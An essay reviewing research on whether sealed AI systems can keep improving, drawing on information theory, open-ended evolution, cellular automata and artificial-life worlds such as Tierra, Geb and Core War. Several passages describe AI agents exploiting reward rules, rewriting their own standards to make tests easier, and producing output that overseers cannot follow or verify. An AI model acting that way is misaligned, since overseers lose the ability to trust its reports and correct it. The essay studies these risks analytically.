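Perhaps the system could think its way past the library. Information theorists have a general limit on this, the data-processing inequality. Let *M* be something unknown about the world, *D* the observations a system has, *B* its background knowledge, and *Y* whatever it works out from them. Then

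*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *D*, *B*).

*I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, no amount of processing can extract more information about the world than the evidence and background knowledge already contain. Random guessing does not help if the random numbers are independent of *M*. An AI sealed today could estimate from climate records how often it rains in Lisbon in March, but it could never find out whether it rained there on a particular day after the seal closed.

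The inequality holds as long as *M* can influence *Y* only through *D* and *B*. If the system reads a thermometer, it has a new *D* and its limit goes up.

Having information is different from being able to use it, and Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a search. A string of *n* = 1,024 digits contains a single 1 in a random position, and the rest are 0s. Naming the position takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, all of which are in the string. A system with time to inspect only the first *b* digits gains, on average,

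log₂ *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) × log₂(*n* − *b*)

bits. If it inspects 512 digits, that comes to 10 − ½ × 9 = 5.5 bits. Half the time it finds the 1 and gains all ten bits. The other half of the time it learns only that the 1 is among the remaining 512 digits, which is worth one bit. More computing time moves the figure from 5.5 towards ten, although nothing new has entered the system. No amount of time moves it past ten.

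Zenil and colleagues also ran a small experiment on both sides of this distinction. They wrote 11,250 simple rules for generating sequences of 0s and 1s, and picked 48 as targets. In the first part, every method saw the same 16 digits of a sequence and predicted the next 64. One method searched the list for all the rules consistent with those digits and averaged their predictions. It was right 75% of the time, while a small neural network trained on the same digits was right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. The search method did better without any new evidence, but the true rule was always on its list, so it was given a good part of the answer in advance.

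In the second part, systems started with eight digits and added one more in each of 14 rounds. One system used its own predictions as the extra digits. It finished at 54% accuracy and identified the right rule for 1 of 48 targets. Another received true digits at random positions, finished at 99%, and identified the right rule for 42 of the 48. Both were consistent with all the evidence they had accepted, so a check for internal consistency could not have told them apart.

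The inequality explains why the first system failed. Identifying one rule among 11,250 equally likely ones takes about 13.5 bits, and eight binary digits supply at most eight. The experimenters' choice of rule was a fact about the world outside the system, and the system had no way to deduce it.

### Facts, skills and deductions

Theorems are different because the axioms and rules of logic fully determine what can be proved, although finding the proofs takes work. The rules of chess likewise determine the best move in a position, even if it is hard to find. In Claude Shannon's information theory, a quantity with only one possible value carries no information, so both sides of the inequality are zero for theorems and chess moves. The inequality therefore doesn't limit how many theorems a sealed system can prove or how well it can learn to play chess.

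In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a gap in the theory. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, learned from the rules of its games and a short learning algorithm. Because both are simple to describe, it learned almost nothing by the usual measures, yet it plays better than any human. Those measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would gain nothing from AlphaZero because the rules already determine perfect play, whereas observers with limited computing power gain a lot from it.

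Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for learners with limited computing power. They take the shortest description of some data that a learner can use within its time limit and split it into a model of the patterns and a remainder that looks random. The size of the model is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. The rules produce small shapes, called gliders, that travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, but a limited one does better to learn how gliders move and collide, patterns that aren't written in the rules.

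By this measure, computation alone can create learnable information, which supports the idea that a sealed system can develop. But Finzi and colleagues note that epiplexity counts how much structure a learner takes in, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task. A sealed system could study the Game of Life indefinitely and steadily improve at a task with no practical use.

A related objection to self-improvement uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a pattern. *Complexity and Intelligence* describes attempts to make this argument. Yampolskiy reports a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney that the complexity of the *n*th program in a self-improving series grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. The reason is clearest when the program receives no input and uses no random numbers. Anyone who has the first version can then recreate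 version *n* by running the process *n* times, so the only extra information needed is the number *n*, which takes about 20 bits for a million rounds.

Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. This is true of facts but not of skill, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A short program could play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end, but in practice it would never finish its first move. A program that had worked out the perfect moves and stored them would have nearly the same complexity and could answer at once. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes the general point that a program can improve itself by finding a faster program that does the same job.

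Limits on skill come from the difficulty of the problems. Yampolskiy notes that if certain classes of problems have no fast exact solution, as most computer scientists believe, no gain in intelligence will produce one. A system facing such problems can only approximate, and further gains have to come from more hardware.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann worried about whether a machine could make anything more complicated than itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) returns to his answer. He observed that factories usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things have evolved into more complicated ones, and he proposed a threshold. Below a certain size, each machine builds a simpler one, and above it, machines can build others at least as complicated as themselves. He imagined them assembling spare parts that floated in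 a large container, with no teacher. This does not conflict with Mahoney's proof, because von Neumann meant the difficulty of a machine's tasks, not the length of its description, when he spoke of complication.

### Three conditions for a closed system

Schaul's position paper is about skill. An observer outside the closed system judges the agent's performance but cannot tell it anything, so the agent's feedback must come from a stand-in, such as a reward rule, that the builders install before closing the system. Schaul claims that such an agent can master any ability if three conditions hold.

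The first is feedback that is informative and stays aligned with what the observer wants as the agent changes. Without feedback, Schaul writes, a system merely modifies itself. He points out that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, can correct the agent's behaviour but not the feedback itself, despite its reputation for correcting its own mistakes. An agent that finds a way to collect rewards that the observer would not approve of will go on collecting them.

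The second condition is coverage. A self-improving agent determines what it learns from, so the range of its data will narrow, much as the bag of balls does, unless it keeps exploring everywhere the observer cares about. Good feedback does not guarantee this exploration, because even a judge that ranks every good answer above every bad one is of no use if the agent never tries a good one.

The third is enough memory and computing power. Schaul expects both to keep growing and sets this condition aside. He bases his case on experience with reinforcement learning, especially its record of solving hard problems at sufficient scale, and offers no formal proof.

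In his sealed theorem prover, the proof checker supplies the feedback. Inventing lemmas provides some of the coverage, because the agent can break a theorem it cannot prove into smaller statements that it can prove.

Feedback is much harder to supply outside mathematics. Schaul reviews current methods of training language models and finds that none provides feedback good enough for a closed system. Next-word prediction ties a model to real text, but it doesn't quite match what users want and gives no guidance beyond the training data. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but collecting them breaks the seal. A second model trained to imitate human preferences can be part of the sealed system, but it performs poorly on anything unlike its training examples, and the agent can learn to exploit its mistakes.

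Schaul proposes replacing one general judge with many narrow ones, which he calls language games. A language game is any set of rules for an exchange in language that ends with a score for each player. Debates and negotiations can take this form. Writing a reliable scoring rule for one narrow game is much easier than writing one for good thinking in general. The system then needs a second kind of judge to decide which games are worth playing, and this decision can be made after the agent has played a game for a while, based on whether it benefited. Eventually the agent might invent its own games. Schaul concedes that choosing and inventing games has no well-defined feedback of its own, and that it is an open question whether a substitute such as the agent's rate of learning would be good enough.

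Zhang and colleagues prove that improvement is undecidable in general, which means that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible change to a program, whether the change makes it better. A system can still improve under this restriction. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. It never accepts a harmful change, assuming its axioms are right, but it must miss some good ones.

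### Where the two papers agree and differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from two meanings of "closed". Schaul's prover is sealed off from the world, but it is not a closed loop. Zenil and colleagues accept that such a system can improve while generating nearly all of its own material, as can a program that rewrites its own code and times the result on a trusted benchmark. Because proof checkers and game rules count as grounding, both papers accept that a sealed system can get much better at mathematics or chess. Both reject the idea that a model could do so by predicting its own text.

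They disagree about what happens where there is no checker. Schaul imagines Socrates and his disciples deliberating without interruption for thousands of years, and asks what knowledge they would have produced by now. Under the data-processing inequality, they could have produced an enormous amount of mathematics and come to understand much better everything they knew at the start. But like a sealed community of AI geologists, they would have no way to choose between rival theories of the physical world unless their original observations already favoured one.

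The same reasoning applies to the judge inside the sealed system. To score new drugs correctly, for example, the judge needs information about how they behave in the body, and that information must be in the judge when the builders close the system. If nobody has measured how a particular protein reacts, and existing knowledge does not imply the answer, no number of games will supply it. This is consistent with Schaul's claim, because a system with such a gap lacks aligned feedback, his first condition. But for abilities that depend on unmeasured facts, meeting that condition already requires most of what the system was supposed to find out.

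They also differ over how far the judge can safely change. A fixed chess score is enough for a system to become good at chess. Zenil and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would need the system to improve its standards too. But a system that rewrites its own standards can seem to improve by making the test easier. Schaul takes this danger seriously, and expects a closed system to be limited by time and gradual misalignment. He hopes that using a wide variety of games, and removing poor ones afterwards, will contain the problem. For an actual superhuman system, though, he would not keep the environment sealed, and would have people check the process continually and intervene where necessary.

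Zenil and colleagues say it would count against their claim if a system that only imitates its own output, without independent evaluation or anything equivalent, kept making discoveries in changing fields and outsiders could verify them. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are not such a case, because a checker was part of the work. Schaul's claim is harder to test because, if a sealed prover stalled for years, he could reply that its coverage had been too narrow or its computer too small.

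## Why a finite isolated system stops producing anything new

The data-processing inequality limits what a sealed system can learn about the world, but it doesn't stop the system from inventing things. Another objection to invention is that a finite machine has only finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat itself if nothing disturbs it. Researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to reproduce lifelike behaviour in software, robots and chemistry, have developed this argument most fully, and they usually contrast such machines with biology.

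Life has kept producing new forms for more than 3.5 billion years, although the underlying chemistry and physics have hardly changed, and it shows no clear sign of stopping. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about a trillion species of microbe alone. Biologists and computer scientists call this continued production open-ended evolution. Some of them require only that novelty keeps appearing, while others also require complexity to grow without limit. The review *Open-endedness in synthetic biology* counts technology, science and art as open-ended too. Simulated worlds such as Tierra have had much more trouble sustaining open-ended evolution.

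### The recurrence bound

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) uses about the simplest system that can show the problem, an elementary cellular automaton. This is a row of *w* cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, with the ends joined to make a ring. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

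The row as a whole has 2ʷ possible states, and under a fixed rule each state has exactly one successor. If the row ever returns to an earlier state, it must therefore repeat everything that followed. It can't avoid doing so for more than

*t*ₚ = 2ʷ

steps, because by then it has run out of new states. This limit is the Poincaré recurrence time.

Most automata repeat far sooner. Rule 30, known for its intricate patterns on wide rows, sets a cell to 1 when the left neighbor, the cell itself and the right neighbor are 100, 011, 010 or 001, and to 0 otherwise. A ring of three cells that starts as 100 becomes 111, then 000, and stays there, so it visits only three of its eight possible states.

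The argument applies to any deterministic machine with finite memory, not just cellular automata. This includes a machine that rewrites its own program, because the program is stored in memory and is therefore part of the state. The argument fails if the machine uses true random numbers, since the same state can then lead to different successors, although Adams and colleagues suggest that even a random system might repeat itself approximately.

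### Unbounded evolution and innovation

The biosphere is also finite, so Adams and colleagues needed a definition that a finite system could meet. They divide a system into two interacting parts, the organism and the environment, and let the organism's rule change over time. They then compare the organism with isolated automata of the same width whose rules stay fixed.

An organism shows unbounded evolution if its sequence of states, or its sequence of rules, runs for longer than *t*ₚ without repeating, where *t*ₚ is 32 steps for an organism of five cells. It shows innovation if no isolated automaton of the same width could produce its sequence of states from any starting state under any single rule. Open-ended evolution requires both.

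The second condition, innovation, excludes the trivial case of a short stretch cut from a very long fixed-rule automaton, which might keep changing for a long time only because new patterns kept arriving at its edges. Innovation is also easier to apply to large systems, whose recurrence time could exceed the age of the universe. However, it excluded very little in the small systems that Adams and colleagues tested. More than 99% of the runs counted as innovative in two of their three designs, so nearly all the difficulty lay in outlasting *t*ₚ.

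### Three ways of changing the rule

The three designs differ in what changes the organism's rule.

- **State-dependent.** The next rule depends on the organism's cells, its present rule and the environment's cells. The program measures how common each three-cell pattern is in the organism and in the environment. Wherever a pattern that occurs in the organism is at least as common there as in the environment, the program reverses the rule's output for that pattern. In a worked example, 101 is the only such pattern, and reversing its output turns Rule 30 into Rule 62.
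- **Environment-driven.** The environment has eight cells, and at each step their values simply become the organism's next rule. The organism's own state makes no difference.
- **Random.** Each of the eight entries in the rule flips with a fixed probability, 50% in the main experiment.

In the state-dependent and environment-driven designs, the environment is an ordinary automaton with a fixed rule. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both conditions.

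| Organism's width | Steps to outlast | State-dependent, environment of equal width | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment-driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 128 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

Adams and colleagues conclude that state-dependent rules do best, meaning that they continue to perform well as the system grows. But the environment-driven design has the highest score for the three smallest organisms. Its score then drops, and the researchers found no open-ended runs with eight or more cells. An eight-cell environment must repeat within 256 steps, and usually does much sooner, after which it supplies no new sequence of rules.

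This makes the comparison less decisive than it sounds. A wider environment might make the environment-driven design work, but the copying scheme can't use a ninth cell, and Adams and colleagues count the need to redesign it as a failure to scale. Their state-dependent scheme works with an environment of any width because it uses the frequencies of patterns. An environment-driven scheme could presumably do the same, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would work. All the statistics also come from organisms of three to seven cells.

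The random design fails because every cell in the row eventually happens to hold the same value. From then on, every cell has identical neighbours, so all the cells change together under any rule, and the row can only be all 0s or all 1s, even if the rules keep changing.

For every organism width tested, the state-dependent design produced no open-ended runs when the environment was half as wide as the organism, and the share of open-ended runs rose as the environment grew from equal width to 2.5 times as wide.

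Later work complicates the claim about state-dependence. Adams (2021), in *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata*, let two three-cell automata change their rules at every step. No run was open-ended when each rule depended only on the other automaton's state or on both states together. Some runs were open-ended when the program chose at random at each step which of the states would count, but those random choices came from outside both automata. López-Díaz and colleagues judged state-dependence necessary but not sufficient after simulating networks of 100 on-off switches for a million steps and scoring them on how often new lasting patterns of activity appeared. Ordinary deterministic networks scored close to zero because each settled into a single cycle, although 100 switches have about 10³⁰ possible states.

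### What the bound implies for AI

A row of 300 cells has a recurrence bound of 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. A computer that took a billion billion steps a second would need more than 10⁵⁴ times the age of the universe to reach it. Those 300 cells hold less than 40 bytes, about as much as a short text message. The model that Fan and colleagues allowed to edit itself has 27 billion weights, and at 16 bits per weight its bound has about 130 billion digits. Running out of states will therefore never be the reason an AI system stops developing.

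Real systems can still get stuck early, as the three-cell ring and the 100-switch networks did. This happens because of how they move through their states, such as when a model that trains on its own samples loses variety by chance, and the bound doesn't predict when it will happen. Avoiding repetition also doesn't make a system inventive. For example, a 300-cell counter that adds one at each step visits every possible state before it repeats.

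Adams and colleagues' paper is also limited as evidence that isolation causes stagnation, because its definitions apply only to a part of a system that interacts with another part. A lone automaton with a fixed rule scores zero by construction, and the researchers say they built the definitions to exclude it. The recurrence bound is a mathematical fact about such a system, but the system's failure to be "open-ended" follows from how the researchers chose to define the term.

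Their positive results, however, come from sealed worlds. In the state-dependent design, nothing enters from outside once the run has begun. The organism has seven cells, the environment has seven, and the current rule takes eight bits, so the whole system has 2²² states, about 4.2 million, and must repeat within that many steps. To meet the definition, the organism only has to go more than 128 steps without repeating. An AI agent in a sealed box could meet it in the same way if the box also held something rich enough to interact with, such as a simulated world or a population of other agents. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that every physical system is finite, so endless novelty, if real systems have it at all, must come from outside the individual. A simulated world or other agents would be outside the individual even if they were inside the box.

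The Earth supports this reading. Adams and colleagues point out that the biosphere's inputs are fairly simple and uniform, mainly sunlight and geochemical energy, so its complexity probably arises within it. Of the inputs listed earlier, life has received plenty of energy and very little instruction. It has also had an entire planet to work with, and an AI laboratory would have to put a substitute for that planet inside the environment before sealing it. A simulated environment that is too small stops producing anything new, much as the half-width environments did.

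### Evolution that no algorithm can predict

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, drop the assumption of finiteness and study deterministic, computable systems that can have infinitely many states, like a computer with unlimited memory. They call a system adapted at a given moment if a short program can reconstruct its environment from its state. For example, an organism that needs to find food on a grid is adapted if a short set of rules, applied to its genetic code, yields the food's coordinates. Because the environment may change, they require only that the system be adapted at infinitely many moments.

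They also need a measure of complexity that a trivial program can't keep raising. A program that prints every string of 0s and 1s in order produces strings of ever higher Kolmogorov complexity without doing anything interesting, so they use measures that give low values to both random and regular strings. One of these, sophistication, counts only the structured part of an object's shortest description, like epiplexity without the time limit. A system has strong open-ended evolution if its complexity keeps reaching new highs and doesn't fall far in between.

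Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that if a system evolves in this strong sense, no algorithm can compute the moments at which it is adapted. If one could, the algorithm and a number *n* would determine the *n*th adapted moment, and running the system up to that moment would give its state. Whenever *n* looks random, as it often does, all the structure in this description would be in the algorithm and the system's rule, whose lengths never change. Sophistication would therefore keep dropping back to nearly the same low level, which contradicts the assumption of strong open-ended evolution. They add that any one algorithm can identify only a finite number of the adapted states, so no single fixed evaluator could keep identifying them forever.

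This limits prediction but doesn't prevent a system from evolving. Like the proof by Zhang and colleagues that improvement is undecidable in general, it leaves open whether a particular system will get better. It doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because they have finitely many states. In principle, anyone could learn everything a real machine would ever do by running it until it repeated a state, although 2³⁰⁰ steps would be too many to run in practice.

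The proof also covers only three measures of complexity. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that it extends to similar ones, but they concede that a known method of generating complex strings appears to contradict the conjecture. Their one example of strong open-ended evolution adapts a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It starts from a single program and repeatedly replaces it with a nearby mutant that names a larger number. No computer could run this search, because it would have to solve the halting problem, which means determining for any program whether it will ever stop. So the paper doesn't show that a computable system can meet the strong standard.

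*Biological arrow of time* (2024) proposes that living things deal with undecidable problems by adding levels of organisation, each of which simulates the level below and solves problems that are undecidable there. If so, a sealed system could in principle grow new levels too, but the proposal is an interpretation of biology, and nobody has demonstrated it in a machine.

### Novel to whom

The 300-cell counter suggests that a definition of open-endedness has to specify who finds the output new. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines it relative to an observer, who watches a system produce a series of artefacts, such as designs, proofs or game strategies, and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Schaul, who described the sealed theorem prover, co-wrote the paper. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's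 error in predicting artefact *T* after studying the first *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable.

- **Novel:** for any *t* and any later *T*, there is an even later *T*′ for which the average of ℓ(*t*, *T*′) is greater than the average of ℓ(*t*, *T*). Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- **Learnable:** for any *t* < *t*′ < *T*, the average of ℓ(*t*′, *T*) is less than the average of ℓ(*t*, *T*). Studying more of the history always helps.

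A television showing random static is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns that it is static and stops being surprised. A television that jumps to an unrelated channel every few minutes isn't open-ended either, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. A counter stops being open-ended once the observer works out that it is counting. Open-endedness also depends on who is observing. If a system designs aircraft, a mouse can't learn from the designs, a human engineering student can, and an alien that knows far more may find nothing new in them.

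Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks were not rich enough and its neural network was too small. Similarly, organisms in the cellular automata lasted longer in wider environments.

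Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system's output can be novel and learnable without the system getting better at anything. They study an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, and ask how much information about its environment the agent needs to reach a given average reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep improving in a way that makes this amount grow in proportion to time. An environment with finitely many actions can't be open-ended, because the agent never needs more information than it takes to name one action. With 1,024 possible actions, that is 10 bits.

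Their example of one that does qualify has an endless row of switches, each of which adds or subtracts an unknown amount. An agent that only ever considers the first 50 switches never needs more than 50 bits of information, while one that steadily widens its range can keep finding more that is useful. The definition covers only these simple choice problems so far. Still, it gives a reason to consider the environment as well as the agent's intelligence, because an agent can't keep finding useful information in an environment that has only a little of it.

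Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system is open-ended only relative to an observer. If nothing leaves a sealed system, it can't be open-ended for people outside, however inventive it is, because they receive no artefacts. If they open it after a long time, they may find results they can't follow. Hughes and colleagues say that a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from what it makes, and that this is also a safety problem because people can't oversee what they don't understand. A complete record of the intermediate steps would help if someone read it, since learnability depends on studying the history.

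The system might instead be its own observer. Hughes and colleagues accept this in principle and cite AlphaGo, which in self-play faced its own strategy as an opponent and learned from the surprises. But they require the observer to fix its measure of prediction error in advance, without knowledge of the system, because otherwise it could ignore the real output and declare the system open-ended based on artefacts it had made up. AlphaGo could not change what counted as winning a game of Go, but a sealed system that can rewrite its own standards of judgement doesn't meet the condition, and its own report that it is still discovering new things would be very weak evidence.

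## Evolution experiments in artificial worlds

Researchers have run evolution inside closed computer programs since about 1990. Most of these programs are nearly sealed environments. An experimenter writes the rules, puts in one or a few starting organisms and lets the program run. The organisms mutate at random, and their success at copying themselves determines which survive.

### Tierra and Avida

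Thomas Ray, an ecologist, wrote Tierra in 1990. Its organisms are short programs that share one stretch of memory on a simulated computer. Ray chose the computer's instructions, about thirty in all, so that a program would usually still run after a random change. According to *The artificial life lesson*, an essay on four decades of digital evolution, Ray started with a single ancestor 80 instructions long, which only copied itself into free memory. A scheduler gave each program slices of processor time, and a "reaper" killed programs when the memory filled up. Ray set no goal beyond that. A shorter program needs fewer steps to copy itself, so it tends to leave more descendants.

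Ray had expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but the first run of Tierra that didn't crash produced a complex ecology. Within hours some descendants had shrunk to 45 instructions. Parasites also appeared. These programs had lost their own copying routine and used a neighbour's instead, and hosts then evolved defences against them. Ray had not written parasitism into the rules, so Tierra remains the standard example of new behaviour evolving in a sealed world.

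Long runs continued to produce variants after that, but most of them used the same few survival strategies, and no later innovation was as significant as parasitism.

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown began a successor, Avida, at Caltech in 1993. Avida gives each program private memory and a place on a two-dimensional grid. It rewards programs for carrying out logic tasks, and populations evolve the ability to do some complicated ones. But the experimenters write the list of tasks, so it has the same role as the stock of conjectures in Schaul's theorem prover. Once a population can do everything on the list, the rewards don't favor any new abilities.

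### Counting the innovations that last

Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and their colleagues devised a way to measure whether a run has levelled off, a judgment that can seem subjective. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) treat an evolving system as a population of components, which can be genes, whole genotypes or, for fossils, families of species. Each component has a counter that rises by one for every time step it exists, because they reason that useful innovations persist and useless ones usually disappear. They calculate three statistics from these counters.

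- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the sum of their counters divided by the diversity.
- New activity is the sum of only those counters that have just passed the level luck could explain, again divided by the diversity.

A world with three components aged 10, 40 and 50 steps has a diversity of 3, a total activity of 100 and a mean activity of about 33.

The researchers run a "shadow" beside the real run to find out what luck could explain. Whenever an organism is born or dies in the real run, the shadow picks a random member of its own population to reproduce or die, so components in the shadow can persist only by chance. The researchers call a world unbounded if its total activity keeps growing while new activity stays above zero.

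Bedau and his co-authors applied the test to the fossil record, using datasets of 7,111 families and 3,358 marine animal families. They also applied it to Echo, a world by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate over resources. The fossil record passed because diversity kept rising, though they acknowledge that part of the rise may be a sampling effect, since recent rocks have yielded more fossils. Echo failed throughout the workable range of the three settings they varied, including mutation rate. With almost no mutation, or with mutation in nearly every birth, it did no better than its shadow. At moderate rates, and with frequent interactions, it produced useful innovations but reached a ceiling.

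*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997), an earlier paper by the same group, tested Evita, a world of self-copying programs much like Tierra's. Evita also lacked the strong upward trends of the biosphere.

### Geb, the world that passed

Agents in Alastair Channon's Geb have only one another to cope with, because the world has no food, tasks or score. His *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006) describes the world as a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each with room for one agent. An agent's genotype, a string of 0s and 1s, determines how its small neural network grows. The network's inputs are the outputs of neighbours' networks, and its outputs can make the agent turn left or right, move forward, reproduce with the agent in front or kill it. Every agent starts with the shortest possible genotype, a single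 0.

A typical run of Geb lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. Total and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive. Geb was therefore the first artificial system without continuing human input to pass the test, though it did so in a different way from the biosphere.

| System | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
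|---|---|---|---|
| Echo's random shadows | bounded | zero | zero |
| Echo at moderate mutation rates, with frequent interactions | bounded | positive | bounded |
| Fossil record | growing | positive | bounded |
| Geb | bounded | positive | growing |

Geb can't accumulate more and more kinds of organism as life on Earth did, because 400 agents with at most 20 neurons each leave room for only a species or two at a time. Geb's total grows because useful components last longer and longer while new ones keep being added. Bedau and his co-authors had mentioned this kind of growth in a footnote and said they had never observed it.

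Channon then found two weaknesses in the test Geb had just passed. The shadow drifts, so after millions of steps it no longer shows what chance would do to the real population. A single component that never dies can also keep raising the mean forever. Channon therefore reset the shadow to match the real run every 1,000 steps, and credited a component only when it survived in the real run and died out in the shadow. He also checked the median, which one immortal component cannot raise. The median had been inconclusive under the old method, but under the new one it kept growing in a typical run, and new activity was still positive.

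Carlo Maley, a computer science researcher at the University of New Mexico, challenged the test for open-ended evolution in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999). He built a series of toy models until, by his account, some passed, and found them so underwhelming that he concluded open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measured. Channon denies that they passed, because one had less new activity than its shadow, another had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley examined both only during their early growth. Channon also cites Stout and Spector, who tried and failed to pass the revised test with deliberately unlifelike systems.

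I think Channon has the stronger argument about Maley's models, but Maley's doubt still applies to Geb. A passing score shows that components persist because selection favours them, but not what they do. Channon concedes that nobody can in practice understand, or even identify, the new behaviours as they emerge in Geb. Hughes and colleagues' definition requires an observer who can learn from the output, so Geb has not been shown to meet it. "Unbounded" here means that the curve was still rising when Channon stopped the run.

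### Why the others stall

When an artificial world stops producing innovations, people usually blame a world that is too simple, tasks that are fixed, or a computer that is too small. These causes are hard to separate because people with bigger computers also tend to build richer worlds.

A fixed list of tasks can't fully explain why evolution levels off, because Tierra and Echo levelled off without one. In their experiments, Stout and Spector found that simple scoring rules force a trade-off between producing new things and keeping old ones. They concluded that getting both requires a rule that keeps changing in a way that leaves earlier adaptations useful. Geb's agents create something like this changing rule for each other, since every improvement in one agent changes the problem for its neighbours. But Echo's agents also interact, and Echo still levelled off, so interaction isn't enough.

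Geb is the best evidence that limited computing power is not the only obstacle. Channon's forty runs and their shadows took about three years of computing on a single 1-gigahertz processor, which is very little by current standards. Small populations did cause trouble, however. Eight of the forty runs went wrong, five through near-total extinction and three because the only surviving species stopped reproducing. In one of these, a mutation had left every agent turning on the spot and trying to kill. Channon then introduced a few agents from another run, and they quickly replaced the stuck population. This suggests keeping several separate populations inside a sealed AI system, so that agents from one can replace another that fails.

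A world can also stall because it fills up. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, a 2026 experiment, includes two runs on grids of cells controlled by small neural networks. In one, a limited budget kept cells dying, so there was always empty space and many lineages survived. In the other, with no budget, the grid filled, few cells died, few new agents formed, and the pattern settled into stable colonies. These are single runs, but the difference doesn't seem to come from computing power. Tierra's reaper also makes room in this way.

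Another approach is to evolve the challenges as well. POET, from 2019, evolved obstacle courses together with the simulated two-legged walkers that had to cross them. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it tested walkers from one course on others. The original version could vary only a few features, such as gaps and stumps, and eventually ran short of new courses. A later version could generate much more varied terrain and kept producing new courses for longer. Because the basic method stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence for the explanation that the world was too simple.

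DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, generated three-dimensional worlds and games with varying goals, objects and other players, and adjusted the tasks to what each agent could already do. AdA, the agent in Hughes and colleagues' example, trained in a successor to XLand. Hughes and colleagues attributed its plateau to both its tasks and its network, so the example doesn't separate the proposed causes.

### Programs that fight in Core War

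Most of these worlds relied on random mutation. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model instead. Its world is Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer, typically with 8,000 memory cells. The computer doesn't distinguish code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent or itself. Some warriors scatter instructions that stop any program that executes them, and others copy themselves faster than the enemy can destroy the copies.

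The score rewards both survival and killing. A fight between two warriors awards two points at a steady rate, split equally among those still alive. A warrior that kills its opponent halfway through earns half a point in the first half and a full point in the second, so it wins 1.5 to 0.5.

The researchers first evolved warriors against fixed targets, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to write and modify the programs. Warriors that it wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of 294 human-designed warriors on average. The researchers then ran 1,000 rounds of modification and testing against each human warrior separately. 96.3% of the human warriors lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior. But a single evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of them on average, because it had specialised in its own opponent.

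In the full method, each new warrior has to beat all the previous champions, so the problem changes every round. This is called the "Red Queen" dynamic, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. Kumar and colleagues ran it from 96 different starting warriors and tested the results against 317 human designs that had played no part in selection. Over successive rounds, the warriors did better on average against these designs. One beat or drew with about 85% of them.

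The search kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, defined by how many parallel processes it started and how much memory it touched, and performed markedly worse without this. Keeping the last ten champions instead of only the latest one cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. In these cycles, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so a run keeps changing without making progress.

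The warriors' behaviour also changed less with each round, partly because each new opponent was a smaller share of a growing crowd. Warriors from different starting points came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. This similarity surprised the researchers, who compare it to the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The tendency is weak and shows up only across many runs, but it suggests that the warriors were moving towards a good general-purpose strategy for Core War, and that kind of progress eventually ends.

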